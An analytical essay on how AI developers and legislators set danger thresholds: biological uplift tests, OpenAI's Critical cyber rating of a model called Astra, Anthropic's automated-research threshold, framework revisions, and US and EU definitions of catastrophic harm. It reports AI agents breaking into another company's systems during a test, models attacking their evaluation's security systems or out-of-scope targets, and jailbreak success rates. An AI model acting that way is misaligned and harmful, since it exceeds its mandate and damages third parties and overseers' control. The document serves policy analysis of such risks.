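Small marginal risks can compound. Suppose that each of five successive models raises a beginner's chance of success by 20% over the one before. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest, but the fifth model would give the beginner about two and a half times the original chance (1.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.5). A regulator who always compares a new model with its predecessor might never classify any release as dangerous.

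A fixed baseline prevents this but becomes outdated. Hong and colleagues even blocked AI summaries in search engines, so their comparison group had a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use. A new model could look very dangerous compared with that group even if banning it would change nothing. The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer considering one release needs to know what that release adds, while a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines and disease surveillance needs to know how much AI adds in total.

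### Do the tests measure danger?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses "construct" for something that people cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and must infer from what they can observe. In one example, American healthcare providers wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but used software that predicted future costs. Costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had cost less in the past than other patients with the same needs, so the software could predict costs accurately and still choose the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

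"Dangerous biological capability" is also a construct, and a high score on a written test may be a misleading measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach would ask whether the test covers every important part of the construct, whether it agrees with other good tests, and whether it predicts related results that it doesn't include. Written virology questions don't test manual skill. Hong and colleagues chose models with strong scores on biology benchmarks, but the models gave no clear advantage in the laboratory. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

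Construct validity is a matter of degree and depends on context, a point *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also stresses when it applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' answers. A written test could therefore be a fairly good guide to how much a model helps specialists but a poor guide to how much it helps beginners.

Even a numerical pass mark has to be interpreted. On one of its long virology tests, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81, but the more capable Mythos 5 scored 0.77, partly because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic concluded that the lower score didn't indicate weaker ability. That was probably right, but it means experts were correcting the test using an idea of danger that the test was supposed to measure.

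Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure a construct from disputes about what it means. Two researchers who both care about help for beginners might disagree about measurement, with one favoring written tests and the other laboratory trials. A disagreement over whether help for experts should count is about meaning. Jacobs and Wallach call disputes about meaning "debates about values" and want people to hold them openly, because mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people the decision affects. The revision of CB-2 largely concerns meaning, since it changed which kind of help counts.

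### What better tests would end

Better tests can settle part of this question, though some researchers expect them to settle all of it. A larger trial could show whether a given model doubles beginners' success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power takes about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible. Similar trials with specialists could replace much of the guesswork about CB-2, and repeated trials could show which cheap automated tests predict laboratory results.

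As with the regulators' cut-offs, a clear enough result could settle whether a particular model is dangerous even if people still disagree about the threshold. Hardly anyone would call a model harmless if a trial showed that it made beginners ten times as likely to succeed.

Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 that June. Even a trial six times as precise would have tested models that their developers had since replaced. Regulators will often have to decide before the relevant trial is complete, and in those cases they need a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

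A trial cannot settle whether to measure uplift for beginners or experts, whether to compare the model with the old internet or the newest rival model, or whether to set the tolerable limit at an uplift of 1.5 or 3. Researchers also cannot ethically run the most direct test, in which volunteers try to build and use a real weapon. They have to infer that risk from harmless substitutes, and somebody has to decide how much safety margin to leave for what the substitutes miss.

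## Thresholds that developers set for themselves: cyberattack and automated research

A developer's claim about hacking is easier to check than one about biology, because testers can let a model attack a computer network they built for the purpose, but nobody can ethically test a biological weapon. The claim that AI speeds up AI research is harder to check than either, because it compares what happened at a company with what would have happened there without AI. In 2026 OpenAI judged that a model had crossed its highest threshold for hacking, and Anthropic judged that it had met a threshold for automated research.

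### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For each area, OpenAI describes two levels of capability in words. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

OpenAI uses tests as proxies for these descriptions. It runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and for each test it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. If the results are unclear, it can order slower work, such as attacks by experts or laboratory studies. The scores inform the rating, but the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

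OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A High model needs safeguards before release and tighter security while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards for Critical models.

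### The words that need judgement

The cybersecurity thresholds refer to exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
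| Critical | Without human help, find flaws of every degree of severity and build working zero-day exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel" |

Testers can establish whether an exploit works and whether anyone helped the model. But if a model breaks into six of 20 well-protected systems, no further experiment will show whether six is "many". A system that counts as "hardened" this year may not count as hardened next year, because defences improve.

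OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* words the High level differently from the framework and includes developing working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". This is close to the framework's definition of Critical. The two levels differ mainly in the number of systems, the range of severity and whether humans help, so the choice between them can depend on how someone reads "many".

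### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. As with the biological ratings of 2025, it acted without having confirmed that the model had these capabilities.

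By then OpenAI was also dealing with an accident from July, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both events as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

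On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of developing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. When experts set it against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, it found new flaws in both and turned them into working exploits.

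In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber features open only to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

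### What the rating left to management

The published results are good evidence that Astra can break well-protected software without step-by-step guidance. They are weaker evidence that it can do this to "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes one browser, one operating system and a set of flaws in a single browser component. The rating therefore doesn't follow from the scores alone, but a reasonable person could still accept it, because the same browser or operating system may run on a huge number of computers, and OpenAI may have had results that it didn't publish.

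Once OpenAI had made the rating, its own rules required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but didn't specify which ones. The framework had promised an update before any model became Critical, yet *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. The same management therefore specified the safeguards and judged them adequate within a few weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls. Whether this was consistent with "halt further development" depends on whether the rules OpenAI announced in August count as specifying a Critical standard, and the framework doesn't define what would count.

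The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. Astra's other protections, such as separate detectors and closer monitoring of risky accounts, should make repeated attempts less likely to succeed than this. Testers can estimate by how much, but testing can't determine how much remaining risk to accept. The framework asks for a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI published the 91.5% without one.

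The framework also lets OpenAI lower its protections if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its protections wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's safeguards would therefore depend partly on a rival's conduct, even if Astra's abilities hadn't changed.

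### Checking hacking claims from outside

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anyone with such a network and access to a model can count how many steps the model completes, without relying on the developer's score.

A long chain of steps mainly tests reliability. If a model gets one try at each of 32 independent steps and has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it has about a 19% chance of completing the whole attack. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%. A small improvement can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. An evaluator who reports the average number of steps completed will notice this progress earlier than one who reports only complete attacks. Neither measure shows how the model would fare against a real company, unless the simulation has similar defences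 and staff who respond to an intruder.

OpenAI tested whether models in a simulated evaluation would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The Institute also tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, the Institute reported on 28 September that this version completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

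The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The Institute counted completed attacks, and a more skilful model will complete more of those it starts. Neither test shows what happens in ordinary use with every safeguard on. But Astra did worse than its predecessor in the Institute's test, while anyone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have expected it to do better.

### Twice as fast as what?

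Anthropic's threshold for automated research is reached when AI causes a lasting doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, calls it an early-warning threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

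Anthropic's threshold is the point at which its models improve twice as fast as they would if its researchers had no AI to help them. Anthropic can estimate the actual speed from test scores, but it can't observe the speed without AI, because its researchers use AI. The speed of a year ago is a poor substitute, because Anthropic may since have hired more people, collected better data or had a good idea, and its researchers were already using AI then.

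METR spent about 11 weeks on this problem, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

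These figures still don't show whether AI doubled the pace. If the old speed was 1, the new one is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase of 0.9, it added 0.72 and other causes added 0.18. Without the new AI help, the speed would have been 1.18, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6, which is below the threshold of 2. But if AI was already making research 20% faster before October 2025, the old speed without any AI was 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Adding the same 0.18 gives 1.01, and the ratio becomes 1.9/1.01, or about 1.9. This different assumption about earlier AI help brings the ratio close to the threshold, even though every test score is the same.

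The ratio of two speeds also depends on the index's scale. Multiplying every score by a constant or adding a constant doesn't change the ratio, but rescaling the index unevenly does. If a point near the top of the scale represents half as much real improvement as a point lower down, a doubling in points per year isn't a doubling in the rate of real improvement. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two related caveats from METR. The acceleration may be confined to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez.

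### A quarter of the work, but no doubling

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The index was 26% for August 2026, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In September the company still found no sustained doubling of progress.

Both findings can be correct. If the work that Claude led had taken no time, and everything else had continued at the old speed, research would have taken 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, Claude would also have had to make people about 1.5 times as fast at the remaining 74%. It may have done so, but the index doesn't measure that, or whether the work Claude led mattered. A model that runs a quarter of the experiments may contribute little if people choose all the important ones.

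Staff opinions are also hard to convert into an overall pace of research. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A twelvefold gain doubles the overall pace only if it applies to about 55% of the time that research takes. Researchers may still spend the rest of that time waiting for training runs to finish.

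### From "not yet" to "met"

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less confident. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

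METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic largely agreed on the evidence. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold and the interval is so wide, the conclusion depends on whether the company must show that its models have crossed the threshold or that they haven't.

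On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic had to choose whether to judge a single model or a whole research programme, and whether to wait for results or rely on a forecast.

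Few outsiders can check that choice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He also said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

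OpenAI's framework sets a different threshold for automated research. Self-improvement becomes Critical when a model is a superhuman research scientist, or when the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company at METR's central estimate would be at about Anthropic's threshold and well short of a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's lower number makes some sense because reaching it calls for better security and monitoring, whereas reaching OpenAI's calls for a halt until the company has specified safeguards. Measuring research speed can't show whether either company chose the right multiple.

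### How developers rewrite their thresholds

A company can revise its framework faster than a legislature can amend a statute, because it needs only its leadership's agreement. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped scoring models with their safeguards on, which it had come to regard as flawed, and assessed the safeguards separately. It also stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive".

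Anthropic has changed its commitments as well as a definition. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. A threshold can stay the same and still lose most of its effect if the company changes what it will do when a model crosses it.

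By contrast, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach. Before July, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It was also training frontier models without live internet access and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

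### Learning, or moving the line when it binds?

The breach is the best argument for letting companies revise their frameworks. OpenAI had not rated the model involved as Critical, the level at which its strictest rules for development begin, yet the model's agents attacked a real company during an internal test. The old framework had focused heavily on what happens at release, and OpenAI could not have corrected that mistake if the framework had been fixed.

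The case against revision is that a promise is useful only when keeping it requires giving something up. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", and points out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A pledge to pause has no effect until a company has a reason to pause, so if the company drops the pledge shortly before then, the public never gets the protection. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a careful company that stops alone may only let careless ones take the lead. They may be right, but careless competitors existed when Anthropic made the pledge, so their reply would be stronger if they identified what the company had learned since.

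Knowing when the wording changed would help to tell the two explanations apart. If a company fixes new wording before it sees a model's results, it can't have chosen the wording to produce a particular verdict. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons two weeks before it published results for Mythos 5, so outsiders need to know which results it had already seen when it made the revision. The company could also apply the old and new wording to the same results and publish both verdicts, which would show whether the revision changed the verdict for that model. If it did, the company should be able to point to evidence against the old wording that has nothing to do with its release schedule.

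A longer record would show whether revisions tend to loosen or tighten the rules. A company that is learning should sometimes find its rules too lax and sometimes too strict. If the two were equally likely, five relaxations in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Such a run wouldn't prove bad faith, since the early rules may have been too strict, but it would justify asking for better reasons.

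OpenAI's changes after the breach look like learning by these standards. They responded to a specific failure, tightened the rules and required extra computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their answers. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is harder to explain as learning. Its November determination counts somewhat in its favour, because Anthropic applied a threshold to itself before a model had clearly crossed it. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress can attract investors as well as worry them.

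Independent evaluators could examine such records if companies let them. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. The assignments listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* cover alignment, monitoring and the quality of tests, but not where OpenAI should set its thresholds or when it may revise them.

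### A scale that companies could share

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. To compare models, OpenAI suggested combining perplexity with other tests. If companies agreed on such limits, no company could relax its own without the others noticing.

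Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a text of *n* tokens the probability *P*, its perplexity is *P*<sup>−1/*n*</sup>, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity also depends on how the developer divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the probability e<sup>−2000</sup>, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first model's perplexity is e<sup>2</sup> (about 7.4) and the second's is e<sup>1.6</sup> (about 5.0), although they predict the passage equally well.

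Developers could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens, but other problems would remain. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. OpenAI says that society must decide how far such systems may surpass people, but its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

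## Which harms count, and how much risk is acceptable

OpenAI wants society to decide how far AI may surpass people. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have decided the narrower question of how many casualties or how much damage makes a harm catastrophic. None of their current laws specifies how likely such a harm may be before a developer has to hold back a model. European legislators didn't specify this either, and left much of the decision to developers and standards committees.

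### What the state laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York adopted the same definition when it amended the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), as did Illinois in SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

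Two earlier texts defined the category differently, and both used the term "critical harm": California's vetoed bill, available as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act before amendment | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
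|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use that causes mass casualties | Creation or use | "Expert-level assistance" in creation or release |
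| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by a model acting alone | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other conduct by the model | Serious crimes with limited human oversight | Serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; evading the control of its developer or user |
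| Anything else | Grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing |

As the row on cyberattacks shows, whether the current laws count an attack can depend on how closely people supervised the model. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a region's power stations, check and approve each step, and cause $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 would have counted this attack if the model had given them precise instructions. The current laws don't, because people supervised the model throughout. If the criminals had only named the target and left the rest to the model, the same blackout would probably count. The laws do count biological weapons that criminals build with a model's help, and those criminals are equally to blame, so blaming the criminals rather than the developer is a weak defence of the distinction.

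The words "expert-level" also exclude some dangerous help. If a beginner could build a working weapon only with lessons in basic laboratory technique, a developer could argue that those lessons fell outside the definition.

The current laws require a single incident, which the original RAISE Act did not, so they also leave out harm that builds up case by case. If a model acting alone steals $10,000 from each of 150,000 people, a court would have to decide whether the $1.5 billion loss came from one incident or 150,000. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves on different days, or hiring software wrongly rejected a million applicants, the current laws would not count that as a catastrophe.

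The Center for Data Innovation defends leaving discrimination, surveillance and data misuse to other laws, such as Illinois's Human Rights Act, because those laws regulate how people use a system rather than how developers build it. This reasoning is sensible where such a law exists and works, but it doesn't explain why 60 deaths in one accident should trigger a developer's duties when 60 separate deaths don't.

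### How close the connection has to be

A model rarely causes a disaster by itself, so each text also has to specify how much the model must contribute. An early version of SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. This is close to the idea of uplift. In the later version, the test was only whether the model caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

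The original RAISE Act protected developers more when another person did the damage. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended act drops these conditions and requires only a material contribution.

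All the laws except the original RAISE Act also exclude information that people can find elsewhere, but they differ on what counts as available elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller AI model that gave the same answer. The current laws exclude only information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a rival chatbot's answer doesn't count. But they don't require that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. An obscure paper that only a specialist could find and understand might be enough to exclude an answer that a model would give to anybody.

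Some exclusions have little to do with AI. The current laws leave out risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a lawful military operation that killed 200 people with a model's help would not count. California and New York also exclude losses in share value. If a model's failure cut a company's market value by $50 billion without damaging any property, the loss would not count, even though it would be 50 times the financial threshold.

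The definition also affects what companies have to report. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control over a model are critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the breach would not have qualified as a loss-of-control incident unless it had injured someone. The original RAISE Act would have made the breach easier to classify, because it covered models that act on their own initiative if the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

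### How the numbers changed

An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final version requires more than 50. This change widened the definition of catastrophic risk, which is odd because most of the other late changes narrowed the bill. The analysis lists those changes as concessions to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exclusions for public information, share values and the federal government, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The list doesn't include or explain the lower casualty figure.

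At the time of that analysis, Anthropic and a coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were only about a week old.

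New York copied the figure of 50 from California. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The lower figure broadened New York's definition, but other changes weakened the act. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York also dropped a ban on deploying models that create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

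### Twenty million dollars a person

A law that sets its threshold at either 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage implies a rate of $20 million per casualty. The original RAISE Act used 100 casualties and the same dollar figure, which implied $10 million. SB 1047 used "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage, so its rate would be $10 million if "mass casualties" means 50 people and $5 million if it means 100.

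American agencies have their own figure for such comparisons, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 for a measure that lowers everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. The measure prevents one death on average, and the group would pay $13.7 million for it, which is the figure in the Department of Transportation's guidance for analyses with a base year of 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency has long used $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $11.5 million in 2024 prices.

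Both figures lie between the rates in the old and new RAISE Acts. $1 billion corresponds to about 73 deaths at the Transportation Department's value and about 87 at the environmental agency's. A legislature that wanted its two thresholds to match could therefore have defended a number in the seventies or eighties more easily than 50 or 100, though neither of those is absurd.

SB 53's threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although the Assembly committee's summary describes it as "more than 50 deaths". The Transportation Department values an injury in its "serious" class at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries come to about $73 million, yet the law treats them the same way as more than $1 billion of property damage. SB 53's definitions don't specify what makes an injury serious, and a court might use a stricter test than the department does.

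California's two thresholds are alternatives, so an incident that falls short of both doesn't count, even if it does more total harm than an incident that meets one of them. Forty deaths and $900 million of damage would fall below both thresholds, though the total harm would be about $1.45 billion with the deaths valued at the Transportation Department's rate. A legislature that wanted to price harm would add the two amounts, so it would be a mistake to read $20 million as California's price for a life.

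An agency can use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost, when each person's risk is small and nobody knows who will be saved. How much to spend on preventing an attack that could kill many people at once is a different question. People may fear fifty deaths in one attack more than fifty deaths spread across a year's traffic, and they may want to pay more to prevent them. Economists can measure that preference, but legislators still have to decide whether to follow it.

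Inflation will also change the rate without a vote. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, but the definitions in the three current laws include no such adjustment. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $744 million buys today. The implied rate will have fallen from $20 million to about $15 million in today's money, and less damage will be enough for an incident to count as catastrophic.

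Whether the casualty threshold is 50 or 100 hardly matters for some dangers, such as an engineered epidemic, which could easily kill thousands if it kills anybody. The choice matters more for an AI agent that disrupts a hospital or a chemical plant, where an accident with 60 casualties is easier to imagine than one with 6,000.

### A size without a probability

Even if everyone accepted the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, the laws would still not specify how much risk is too much. They call a risk catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material", but they don't define "material" with a number. If two models each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, and one incident would kill 60 people and the other 6 million, the expected death tolls would be 0.06 and 6,000. Both risks would still fall into the same category.

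SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would at least have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a developer and the state attorney general had disagreed about what was reasonable, a court would have had to decide, possibly after the harm had happened. Developers disliked this uncertainty, but a judge with no stake in the release would have made the final decision.

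The current laws have no such rule. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and must then follow it. One company could set its limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and another at 1 in 10, and both could comply if they described their approaches honestly and kept to them. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the auditor checks whether a company has followed the law's requirements, not whether its limit is low enough.

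Starting this way is defensible. Legislators didn't know what limit would be achievable, and once companies publish their thresholds, outsiders can compare them and a later law can copy the best. But customers and investors may reward a company for a permissive limit, while people who never used its model bear part of the risk.

A New York bill would give officials more influence. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) describes it as requiring a state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The latest recorded action is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2026. Officials would still have to interpret "unreasonable", but they would do so before a release instead of leaving it to each company.

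### The European Code's four risks

European developers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the American list, but harmful manipulation doesn't, because a model that misled voters on a huge scale might change an election without injuring anyone or damaging property.

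Developers who sign the Code must always assess these four risks, but they must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Center for Data Innovation therefore slightly overstates the Code's effect when it describes it as narrowing systemic risk to the four. Developers do decide for themselves whether the other risks need assessment. They have to analyse discrimination, for example, only if their own search identifies it as a systemic risk, whereas they have to analyse cyberattacks even if they consider them unlikely.

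Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the Code, with comments from about a thousand participants. Their first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research as risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was on a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that considering risks to fundamental rights and democracy was becoming voluntary.

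The Act's text supports both sides. Its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks identified in international discussions. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and weak models can produce discriminatory results too. This is a fair argument for leaving out ordinary bias in hiring software. It explains the final list less convincingly, because manipulation stayed on it even though fairly weak models can also produce manipulative messages in bulk.

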